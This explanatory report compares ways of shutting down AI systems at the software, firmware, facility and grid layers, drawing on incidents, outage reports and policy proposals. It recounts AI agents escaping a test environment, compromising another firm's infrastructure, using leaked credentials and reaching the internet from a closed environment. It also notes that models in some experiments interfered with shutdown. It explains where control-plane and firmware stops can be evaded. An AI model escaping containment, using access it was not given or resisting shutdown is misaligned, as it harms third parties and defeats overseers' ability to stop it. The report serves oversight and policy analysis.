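# Layered shutdown of AI systems: software, firmware, facility and grid compared

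## What has to stop when an AI system is shut down

Shutting down an AI system means halting a model while it is running. The model is software that runs on specialized chips in a data center, which gets most of its electricity from the public grid. People can therefore interrupt the model at four layers: the software that runs it, the firmware and chips beneath that software, the data center's own electrical system, and the connection to the grid.

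AI shutdown became a political issue in the summer of 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got out of a test environment, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that has not become law, dates from the same month.

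Safety engineers often put several safeguards in series so that harm requires all of them to fail, a practice called defense in depth. Four shutdown layers give the full benefit only if they fail independently, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. Judging whether they do requires knowing what each layer cuts off.

### One request, from the user to the grid

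When someone types a question into a chatbot, the request first reaches a gateway, a program that checks who the user is, applies usage limits and handles billing. A large cluster can have dozens of gateways, each routing traffic independently of the others, according to *PackServe* (2026).

Behind the gateway, a dispatcher looks for a serving engine, the program that holds the model in memory and computes its answers. In the system *ModelLess* (2026) describes, the dispatcher forwards the request within milliseconds if an engine has room and rejects it if no capacity turns up. Other software starts the engines and keeps track of them. ModelLess leaves the initial start to Kubernetes, a common program for launching software across many machines. *Tangram* (2025) describes controller machines that keep a map of the available GPUs (the processors that run most large models) and of every running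 copy of a model. Operators start, stop and configure their machines through this kind of software, called the control plane.

One chip is rarely enough to run a current AI model, which has tens to hundreds of billions of parameters (the stored numbers also known as model weights). *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as running across clusters of processors that serve thousands of customers at once. The chips process the whole question in one go, then produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, reading through the weights again for each. A shutdown can therefore interrupt an answer between any two tokens.

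Each chip depends on firmware, low-level software stored on the device that controls the hardware before the operating system loads and continues to run beneath it afterwards. The chip draws its current through a power supply unit in the server. Upstream of that unit are batteries in an uninterruptible power supply, which cover short interruptions, then on-site generators, which cover longer ones, and finally the grid connection. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) treats power as a layer of the AI system, one that can fail by accident because of voltage swings, overheating or bad wiring.

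An AI agent also acts through software separate from the model, which has to be stopped too. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that a model that "sends" an email only produces a request to send one. A separate program, usually running on another firm's servers, holds the email account and sends the message. Because that program is conventional software, revoking its credentials or closing its account will stop it, whatever the model produces.

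### Where each layer cuts the chain

| Layer | What a stop cuts | Who controls it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | User access, the serving engines, or an agent's accounts and tools | Model provider, the firm deploying the agent, or the cloud operator | The machines themselves, and actions the agent has already set going |
| Firmware and chips | Computation on the processors | Chip maker or regulator | Copies on chips without the mechanism |
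| Facility | Power to particular servers or to the whole building, backup included | Data center operator | Copies in other buildings |
| Grid | The outside electricity supply to the site | Electric utility | Whatever the batteries and generators can carry |

The division of control largely follows Perez, who lists six sites where someone can halt an agentic system. The model, its interfaces to tools, the agent program's server and the model's servers belong to the software layer. The processors are the fifth site, and the power supply, which Perez labels "utility or data center", is the sixth. The building and the grid must be treated separately, because the utility and the data center are different organizations and there are batteries and generators between their switches. Perez also surveyed forty governance instruments and found none in force that covers a stop at the servers, the processors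 or the power supply.

A developer may control only part of this chain. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced an agreement for nearly one gigawatt of computing capacity through Amazon by the end of that year. A developer in that position can stop its own software but may have to ask its supplier to cut the power.

A shutdown mechanism stops only the copies of a model that run on the hardware it acts on. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model on other suitable machines, and large developers routinely do so. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, according to a company account of service faults quoted by Willison (2025). InfoQ (2025) reports that the company wants users to notice no difference between them. A switch built into one manufacturer's chips would not stop the copies running on the other two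 manufacturers' chips.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that an off-switch works well on a model in a known place, but much less well on a process that involves several systems or crosses from one organization into another. The July incident involved such a process. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider cutting electricity best suited to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware.

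Nor does a stop at any layer undo what an agent has already done. Sent messages stay sent, and so do payments.

### Kinds of stop

"Shutting down" can mean anything from slowing a model to destroying it. *Throttling* keeps the model running but slows it or rations access to it. Operators can do this in software, for instance by allotting the model fewer chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes building throttling into the processor through four adjustments to its memory system. It criticizes full-chip shutdown as all-or-nothing, disruptive and a single point of failure.

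*Suspending* means blocking an account, or pausing the model so that its work can resume. Serving systems already pause work for reasons unrelated to safety. *ModelLess* describes putting low-priority requests on hold, or back in the queue, when more urgent work needs the chips.

*Stopping inference*, the running of a trained model, goes further. It ends the processes and clears the weights from the chips' memory, but the stored copy of the weights survives. In *Tangram*'s design, this happens automatically when a copy of the model has been idle for a while. When a new request arrives, the controller finds free GPUs and loads the model again. If an operator of such a system ends the processes but leaves the control plane unchanged, the model will therefore load again at the next request. Noor and colleagues estimate that this kind of reload, called a cold start, takes tens of seconds to minutes.

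*Powering off the hardware* halts everything on the affected machines, including work unrelated to the model. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centers. The paper distinguishes unplugging particular chips or servers from unplugging a whole data center, which means cutting both primary and backup power. Perez warns that a sudden power cut may also corrupt the logs that investigators would need afterwards.

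*Deleting the weights* is the only irreversible step, provided nobody has kept a copy. Neither emergency shutdown nor ordinary retirement requires it. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. It retired Claude Opus 3 under that policy on January 5, 2026 (Anthropic, *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

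Switches also differ in what triggers them. An ordinary off-switch needs someone to send a command, a network to carry it, and equipment at the far end to act on it. If any of these steps fails, the model keeps running.

The alternative is an off-switch that stops the machine when a renewal signal fails to arrive. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes such a design in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026). Each data center chip would need a message from the authorities every minute to keep operating. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* summarizes a related 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips with an "operating license" that run only with valid authorization.

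If a network link breaks, a model with an ordinary off-switch keeps running, while a model that needs renewal stops once its current permission expires. This is an advantage if the model is dangerous, but it can cause disruption or harm if a hospital relies on the model. People must also still decide whether to renew, and Perez notes that the design is only as good as the authority making that decision and the evidence it has. If that authority renews out of habit, the chips run just as they would have without the mechanism.

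### Surgical and blunt interventions

In November 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), which classifies all these options by intervention level, owner and action. The level is the part of the technology where the stop happens, from physical infrastructure up to software and communications. The owner is whoever has technical control at that level and can carry out an order, and is not necessarily the developer.

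The paper mainly contrasts surgical and blunt actions, which are available at different levels. On the network, an operator can block a single internet address or sever connections between many. In the physical infrastructure, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data center. Broader actions cause more collateral damage, so the paper recommends looking for the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will still halt the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or an account may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, the response may need several broad actions at once and more coordination among the owners.

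A software stop can be more selective than a power cut, but only if the operator has both a precise control and the information needed to target it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### The dispute over the term "kill switch"

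Experts disagree about whether "kill switch" is a useful term for AI shutdown. In Hall's article, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and says, "You literally unplug a cable." Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to the metaphor itself because it reduces a web of interconnected technologies to a single switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School would keep the term but define it as "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Perez sides with the critics, arguing that the phrase makes stopping a system sound mechanical and all-or-nothing when it also depends on who has authority to act and on what evidence.

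Vermeer and Baker disagree less than their tone suggests. Vermeer is describing a machine that someone has already located and decided to stop, and says in the same article that a global stop would be "an almost impossible thing to do". They may differ on how often that easier case is the one that matters. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports this, because a local defense ended it, but nobody could have unplugged the agents responsible until someone knew whose they were.

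### Five criteria for comparing the layers

*Reliability* is the likelihood that a stop takes effect when someone orders it. If a utility carries out an order to disconnect a data center that has working generators, the AI system may keep running on generator power.

*Speed* is the time from the first alarm to the halt, including any human steps. Axios reports that under OpenAI's revised procedure, staff who receive an alert about an agent must pause its activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

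*Reversibility* is how easily operators can restore what they stopped. For example, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on June 12, 2026 and had restored it worldwide on July 1.

*Tamper resistance* is how hard it is for anyone, including the AI, to disable a stop or forge a stop command. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

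*Capability-correlated failure* is failure that becomes more likely at several layers at once as the AI becomes more capable. A model that gets better at finding flaws in code becomes a greater threat to both the control plane and firmware, but that skill doesn't let it directly operate a hand-operated circuit breaker.

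## Software: stopping the model's processes and access

Operators have five main ways to stop an AI system in software. They can close user access, end active sessions, stop the model's jobs through the control plane, revoke an agent's credentials, and isolate machines from the network. They may need several at once, because each leaves part of the system running.

### User access and sessions

A provider closes access at the gateway by blocking an account, an access key or an entire model. New requests from the blocked users never reach the serving engines. The engines keep running with the weights in memory and still process requests from anyone the block doesn't cover, which may include the company's own staff and test systems. Closing ChatGPT to the public would not have stopped the agents in the July 2026 incident, because OpenAI was running them itself.

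Ending a session interrupts a single conversation or agent task. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes a system that can do this automatically. The system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, and can refuse to continue the conversation if it finds a possible problem. To do that, it has to recognize that a new request belongs to the same conversation, which is possible only if the developer's application uses certain features, such as a connection that stays open between requests. Without them, the developer can receive an alert, but the system doesn't stop the agent. The system doesn't monitor requests sent through Chat Completions, another OpenAI interface.

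Even a successful block acts only on OpenAI's side of the exchange. The developer's own program may still be carrying out the agent's earlier instructions, so OpenAI tells developers to stop sending out further actions and not to retry the blocked work automatically. The review also runs while the agent is working, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. One field in the alert records whether the system registered a block, but OpenAI cautions that a positive value does not confirm that execution stopped, so somebody still has to check. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly note that whoever issues any shutdown order needs to know how to verify that it worked.

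### Jobs and the control plane

A job is a unit of work that the control plane runs on one or more machines, such as a serving engine or a training run. When an operator deletes a job, its processes end and its chips become free for other work. Deleting the job stops the model, whereas closing access or ending a session only stops someone from using it. The machines, the stored weights and the control plane remain, as do copies of the model in other clusters. The operator also has to prevent the control plane from reloading the model automatically.

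A large provider has many clusters to cover, and OpenAI had hundreds around the world in December 2024. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, large models run across data centers built to avoid single points of failure, and their developers may not control all of those sites. This design keeps a model available when one site fails, but also when an operator stops the jobs at that site.

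Stan's article mainly describes a failed software stop. On September 20, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed off from it. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

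Earlier that month, the company had told members of Congress that it was building an automated shutdown capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). Neither Stan nor TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives a cause for the failure or reports that the model interfered with the stop. The incident is therefore evidence about the reliability of the automatic mechanism, not about whether a model can defeat one.

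### Credentials and network connections

An agent's credentials are the passwords, access keys and tokens that let it use email, code repositories, cloud accounts and other services. Once an operator revokes them, those services reject the agent's requests, although the model keeps running. Sessions already open, however, may last until they expire, depending on how often the service checks that the credentials are still valid.

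An operator can revoke only the credentials it knows about and controls. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's agents used developer keys they had found online to get data from the U.S. Census Bureau. Canceling every credential OpenAI had issued to those agents would not have blocked this access, since only the keys' owners or the bureau could disable the keys.

Revocation also depends on the system that checks credentials. When Google Cloud failed on June 12, 2025, the fault impaired the service that checks what each user and program is allowed to do, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025). Legitimate users lost access. An operator trying to shut down an agent by withdrawing its permissions through the same service might have been unable to do so until the service recovered.

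Network isolation cuts the connections between the affected machines and everything else. An agent on an isolated machine can't reach websites, outside tools or other agents, and users can't reach the model. The model can still compute and use any data and programs on the isolated machines. If operators manage the machines over the same network, isolation also cuts the connection they need to delete the job. They would have to keep a separate management connection or send someone to the building.

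Isolation is only as complete as the rules that enforce it. Before anyone needed to stop anything, the September agent was already in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Isolation is most useful for limiting damage while operators end the processes by other means.

Some companies sell these steps as a package. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt anything from one request to a whole company account and then block the agent's credentials.

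### How fast a stop spreads

OpenAI and Google have published timings for three large incidents in which engineers had to withdraw or disable something in a running service. In the first, OpenAI withdrew a model because of how it behaved toward users. The other two were accidental outages in which ordinary software failed. No AI was working against the engineers in any of these incidents, and a system that resisted could take longer to stop.

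The first case is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had judged the update unacceptable. Late that night staff quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

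OpenAI says the rollback took 24 hours because it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. It was replacing one model with another while people continued to use ChatGPT. A company prepared to cut off its users could presumably withdraw a model much faster. The case suggests that when a problem is serious but not an emergency, a provider makes a quick partial change first, then a slow complete one.

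Google's outage of June 12, 2025 better shows how an emergency command performs, because Google had built the switch in advance. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each incoming request is authorized and within its usage limits. Two weeks before the outage, engineers had added a feature to Service Control, along with a "red button" to turn the feature off.

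At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change containing blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. The database copied the change around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region. Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The red button was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the start, and the rollout was complete within 40 minutes.

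Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central-1, one of the largest, full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. As copies of Service Control restarted there, they all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it, because Google had not programmed them to wait for random intervals before retrying. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases.

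The faulty change reached every region in seconds, but the command to disable it took 40 minutes, even though the switch existed and the engineers knew early on that they wanted to use it. Part of the difference is probably deliberate. Cloud operators usually introduce changes region by region so that a mistake shows up before it reaches everyone. After the outage, Google promised to spread even its globally shared data in stages. An emergency stop that follows the same rule will be slow, but if operators exempt it, a mistaken stop will hit every region at once.

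### When operators can't reach the controls

The third case, OpenAI's outage of December 11, 2024, was a failure of the control plane itself. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), engineers were installing a new monitoring service across its clusters that afternoon. The service caused every machine to send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes API servers, through which people and programs give the control plane its instructions. In large clusters, thousands of machines did this at once, and the servers could not keep up.

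Alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and by 3:16 engineers had identified the cause. They needed to remove the new service through the control plane, but the overload had locked them out of it. They worked in parallel to shrink the clusters to reduce the load, block network access to the administrative interfaces, and add capacity to the API servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they had found the cause, and the last at 7:38.

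An engineer trying to delete a model's jobs in those clusters would have met the same obstacle. The model's processes would not necessarily have stopped on their own. Kubernetes separates the control plane from the data plane, the machines that do the work, and the data plane can largely run without the control plane. OpenAI's services failed because they use a directory to find one another, and the directory depended on the control plane. Saved copies of the directory kept the services running at first, but expired over about 20 minutes. Such an outage looks like a shutdown to users, but some of the underlying processes may still be running.

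Two of the repairs that OpenAI announced afterwards would affect a shutdown in opposite ways. A "break-glass" mechanism, an emergency route that lets engineers reach the API servers under any conditions, would make a software stop more reliable. OpenAI also plans to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane, so that it can run longer without it. This protects users from outages, but it also lengthens the time a model could run while nobody can send it commands through the usual channel.

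OpenAI had a milder version of the same failure 16 days earlier. *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how a change to Kubernetes labels overwhelmed the control plane in three of the company's largest GPU clusters. Engineers moved work out of those clusters by hand, which was harder because the control plane wasn't responding. They then needed their cloud provider's help to add control-plane machines and reduce the number of machines doing other work.

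OpenAI's November change passed through its small clusters safely, and the December one worked in a test cluster, so a shutdown drill on a few machines is weak evidence that the same command will work across a whole fleet. This matters for policy because, according to Stan, an executive order that California's governor signed on September 18, 2026 directs officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. A small-scale check would probably have missed both of OpenAI's failures.

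The problem also affects companies outside AI. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) observes that a fault in a service's dependencies can also break the tools operators need to repair it, and compares OpenAI's lockout with Facebook's large outage of 2021. In June 2025, an outage at Google took down the company's status page, so Google could not post its first public report until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud, which left them with no signal that anything was wrong.

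Google plans to prevent a repeat partly by making Service Control "fail open", so that if one of its checks breaks, the program lets requests through instead of rejecting them. This is sensible for a business that sells computing, since a broken usage check should not cut off thousands of customers, but it is the wrong default for a shutdown. If an operator were using such a check to block a dangerous agent, a fault in the check would restore the agent's access. Operators can set the default separately for each check, but only if they decide in advance which checks a shutdown would rely on.

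A software stop is dependable in ordinary conditions because deleting jobs and blocking accounts are routine operations. It is much less dependable when the incident has also damaged or overloaded the control plane, and an operator may not discover the problem until the command fails.

### Restarting after a stop

Most software stops are easy to reverse because they leave the weights and the machines intact. An operator can restore an account, reissue credentials or reconnect a network. A single serving engine needs only a cold start, which takes minutes at most. Restarting a whole fleet is harder. When Google's programs restarted, they overloaded their own database, and in December 2024 some of OpenAI's clusters remained impaired because many services were trying to download what they needed at once.

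Blocking a single conversation is the narrowest stop, but it can be the hardest to undo. OpenAI's interface offers no general way to resume a conversation that its misalignment monitoring has blocked, so the developer has to review what the agent did and start the task again.

Training runs can last for months and rely on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and the other information the training program needs to continue. If a run stops, operators load the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since it was saved. Developers already need this procedure for hardware faults. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or more than eight a day. Of these, 419 were unplanned. The run still spent over 90 percent of its time on useful training. A well-run training project should therefore lose very little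 computation to a single commanded stop.

Deciding whether to restart takes much longer than stopping. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the paused work item by item, let some resume under new controls, and required changes to the rest. The company says meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

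The September incident led to a second pause, less than three months after the first. An OpenAI employee said the company had stopped all inference for its most capable models until it could strengthen its systems (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI resumed training and internal use on October 23, about four weeks after announcing the pause, and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

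OpenAI did not continue training the model involved in the September incident. TechSpot reports that the company planned a new run with improvements to the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches its developers' intentions. Restarting from a checkpoint restores the model as it was, including any tendency that led operators to stop it. To remove that tendency, they need a checkpoint from before it arose, if they can identify one, or a new run. OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 was straightforward because the company had an earlier version it was content to restore.

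Meanwhile, a shutdown disrupts people who depend on the service. No published case involves a complete emergency shutdown of a widely used AI model, but the Google outage gives some idea of how disruption spreads from one provider to others. GitLab, which hosts software projects, reported two hours and 56 minutes of disruption in its *Incident Review* (2025), with several services failing completely or almost completely. Ventrata's customers had trouble taking orders and payments. The outage also affected the music service Spotify and parts of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025).

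*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organizations that use AI to plan for a shutdown. Such plans would help both the people affected by a stop and the people ordering it. An operator who expects a stop to interrupt hospitals or payment systems has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, but that reason is weaker if users have a working alternative.

### Tamper resistance

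The controls in this layer are themselves software. Operators usually use them over a network, and the control plane accepts instructions from anyone who presents the right credentials. This is convenient, but it makes a stop only as secure as those credentials and the programs that check them.

A model doesn't automatically have access to these controls. A chatbot without tools can't delete a job or restore an account, but operators give an agent accounts and permissions so that it can do useful work. If those permissions are entirely separate from the ones that control its own jobs, the agent has to find a flaw or obtain someone else's credentials before it can interfere. If a company uses the agent to maintain the infrastructure it runs on, the permissions may not be separate at all.

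The evidence so far gives limited reason to rely on software controls. OpenAI's agents have used credentials that nobody issued to them, and in some experiments models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. In the December 2024 outage, a routine monitoring change accidentally locked engineers out of their own control plane for over an hour. A break-glass account for emergency access would help with that problem, but it is also a powerful credential, so operators have to keep it out of the agent's reach while ensuring staff can use it within minutes.

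## Firmware and chips: switches built into the hardware

An operator who has lost the control plane may still be able to turn off the servers through their firmware. Most data center servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main circuit board with its own processor, firmware and, usually, network connection. It runs on standby power, so it works even when the operating system has crashed or the server is off. Data center staff routinely use these controllers to check temperatures, repair software and turn machines on and off remotely.

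The AI chips inside the servers have no comparable switch. Several researchers have proposed one, usually a mechanism that stops the chip unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to control AI through its hardware, found that none of these proposals had a working prototype as of April 2026.

### Turning off a server remotely

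A management controller can usually turn off a server in two ways. In an orderly shutdown, it signals the operating system to close its programs before the server turns off. In a forced shutdown, it cuts power to the processors and memory whatever the software is doing, and any model weights in that memory are lost. The controller stays on, so the operator can restart the machine with another command.

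Each controller typically acts on a single server. To stop a model that spans hundreds of servers, staff need an accurate list of those servers and a program that sends the command to all of them. The list normally comes from the control plane, so if the control plane is down, staff may have to turn off far more machines than necessary.

Whoever owns the servers normally runs the controllers too, which for a developer that rents its computing means the cloud company.

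Because a controller has so much power over its server, operators usually keep controllers on a separate management network. The separation is less effective if both networks rely on the same login service, since one fault could then disable both. Controller firmware can also contain security flaws, which a model skilled at finding them might exploit.

### Chips that need permission to run

A power-off command works only on a server that someone can find and reach. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. The proposals therefore rely on permission that expires.

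*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS assumes that governments would also track who owns these chips and carry out some inspections for tampering.

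*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler version, "offline licensing", which needs no new hardware because a manufacturer could deliver it as a firmware update. The license is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator holds. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.

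When the chip starts, it checks for a license with the chip's own identifier, a valid signature and a serial number it hasn't used before. If it finds one, it records the serial number, adds the cycles granted by the license to its allowance and begins work. The allowance counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license, and it does not compute without one.

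Petrie's sample license grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can request licenses by email or through a website and load them by hand.

Counting cycles is simple because the chip doesn't have to recognize what it is computing. For the same reason, the chip can't stop only dangerous work. Without a license, it halts whatever it is running, whether that is a dangerous model or a hospital's image analysis.

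The firmware design requires a chip that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, blocks downgrades to older versions, and has some memory that its owner can't easily alter. NVIDIA's public documentation suggests that its H100 chip has all three features, although Petrie could not tell how much of the protected memory is free. Without further hardware changes, the design remains vulnerable to someone who can physically tamper with the chip.

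Petrie's 2025 design addresses that weakness by building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or moving data between parts of the chip. Its allowance of operations starts at zero each time the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer returns a license valid only for that number. The block checks the license, raises its allowance and counts down with each operation. If the allowance reaches zero, the function stops working and the chip's results become faulty.

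An attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, whereas normally a single successful attack is enough. Petrie estimates that each block would need under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks that transistor budget looks tight once each block has the kind of tamper protection used in bank cards and payment terminals.

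Ansari also describes an alternative called FlexHEG, which puts enforcement in a single "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is a single point of failure. A licensing scheme from the RAND Corporation has a milder penalty, slowing the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires.

Most of this work aims to make smuggled chips useless or to prevent unauthorized training, not to shut down a runaway AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favors such measures as a supplement to export controls, acknowledges that they are "not intended to achieve perfect security" and would only reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips. Disabling nine out of ten smuggled chips would be a considerable success for a customs agency, but the remaining chips could still be enough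 to keep a dangerous model running.

### How close the designs are to use

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. "Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Needs new chips? | Proponents' estimate | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-based offline licensing | No, if the chip has the right security features | About a year, at best | Near-term if it builds on existing commercial security features; otherwise requires R&D |
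| Operating license with a hardened security module | Yes, for full protection | 18 months to 4 years of technical work | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switch | Yes | A future chip generation | Requires R&D |

The one-year estimate dates from April 2024. Petrie thought a proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six, but acknowledged that an outsider can't know how complicated the work would be inside a particular chip. The estimate assumes a willing manufacturer and a regulator ready to issue licenses. No published source reports that either has come forward, so the delay since 2024 is weak evidence about whether the engineering is hard.

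Ansari estimates that the more secure designs would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have the mechanism. The development figure comes from a 2024 CNAS publication, so the two sources provide only one estimate. If leading chip companies began now, the mechanism would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

CNAS notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the features a shutdown mechanism needs, and that some companies use hardware licenses commercially. Ansari gives the example of Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them. These products mostly protect honest customers from outsiders. A shutdown mechanism has to work against the chip's owner, who may have physical access to the chip, and commercial versions generally don't.

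### How long chips without the switch would matter

Older chips keep running after the first chips with a switch go on sale. Suppose the world's installed AI computing power doubles every 10 months, every new chip has the switch, and nobody retires an old one. After 10 months the total has doubled, so the old chips make up 50 percent of it. After 20 months they make up 25 percent, and after 30 months 12.5 percent. The share without the switch after *t* months is 2<sup>−*t*/*d*</sup>, where *d* is the doubling time in months.

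The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | After 10 months | After 20 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 months | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 14 months | 61% | 37% | 23% |

The figure of about six months that often appears in policy papers, including Ansari's, describes growth in the computing power used to train the most advanced models. A company can train a larger model by using more of its existing chips for longer, so the figure doesn't show how fast the world's chip stock is growing.

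A falling percentage of chips without the switch can also be falsely reassuring. After 30 months in the 10-month case, the old chips make up one-eighth of a total that has grown eightfold, so they provide as much computing power as on the first day. Any model that could run on them at the start still can. The switch matters more for later models that need more computing power than the old chips can supply, and for services that need most of the world's chips to reach their users.

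The count also begins only when the first chips with the switch ship. If they take 18 months to develop and growth continues at the same rate, the stock of chips without the switch will by then be about 3.5 times its present size. If they take four years, it will be about 28 times its present size.

The example also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If a tenth of new computing power lacked the switch, the uncovered share after 30 months would be about 21 percent instead of 12.5, and it would never fall below 10. Full participation is plausible now because few companies make advanced chips. Ansari lists TSMC, Samsung and Intel as of 2023, and warns that the opportunity will shrink if production spreads, notably to China.

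A firmware update could shorten the wait by reaching chips already in use. But the chips' owners would have to install it, and they have little reason to add a switch that can turn off their own equipment. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty.

### The objection that the switch is itself a target

Opponents argue that such a switch would be dangerous, because anyone who gained control of it could turn off computers that people rely on. David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer, calls kill switches "single points of failure" and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" in the company's August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He notes that NVIDIA's chips are also in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars.

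NVIDIA had to reassure foreign customers as well as persuade American lawmakers. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its AI chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

Reber's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the U.S. National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the following year. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* uses the same precedent but acknowledges its limits, since the Clipper Chip put the secrecy of people's messages at risk, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. The article warns that AI agents will soon be part of banking, power and water systems, and that foreign governments won't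 buy technology that Washington can turn off.

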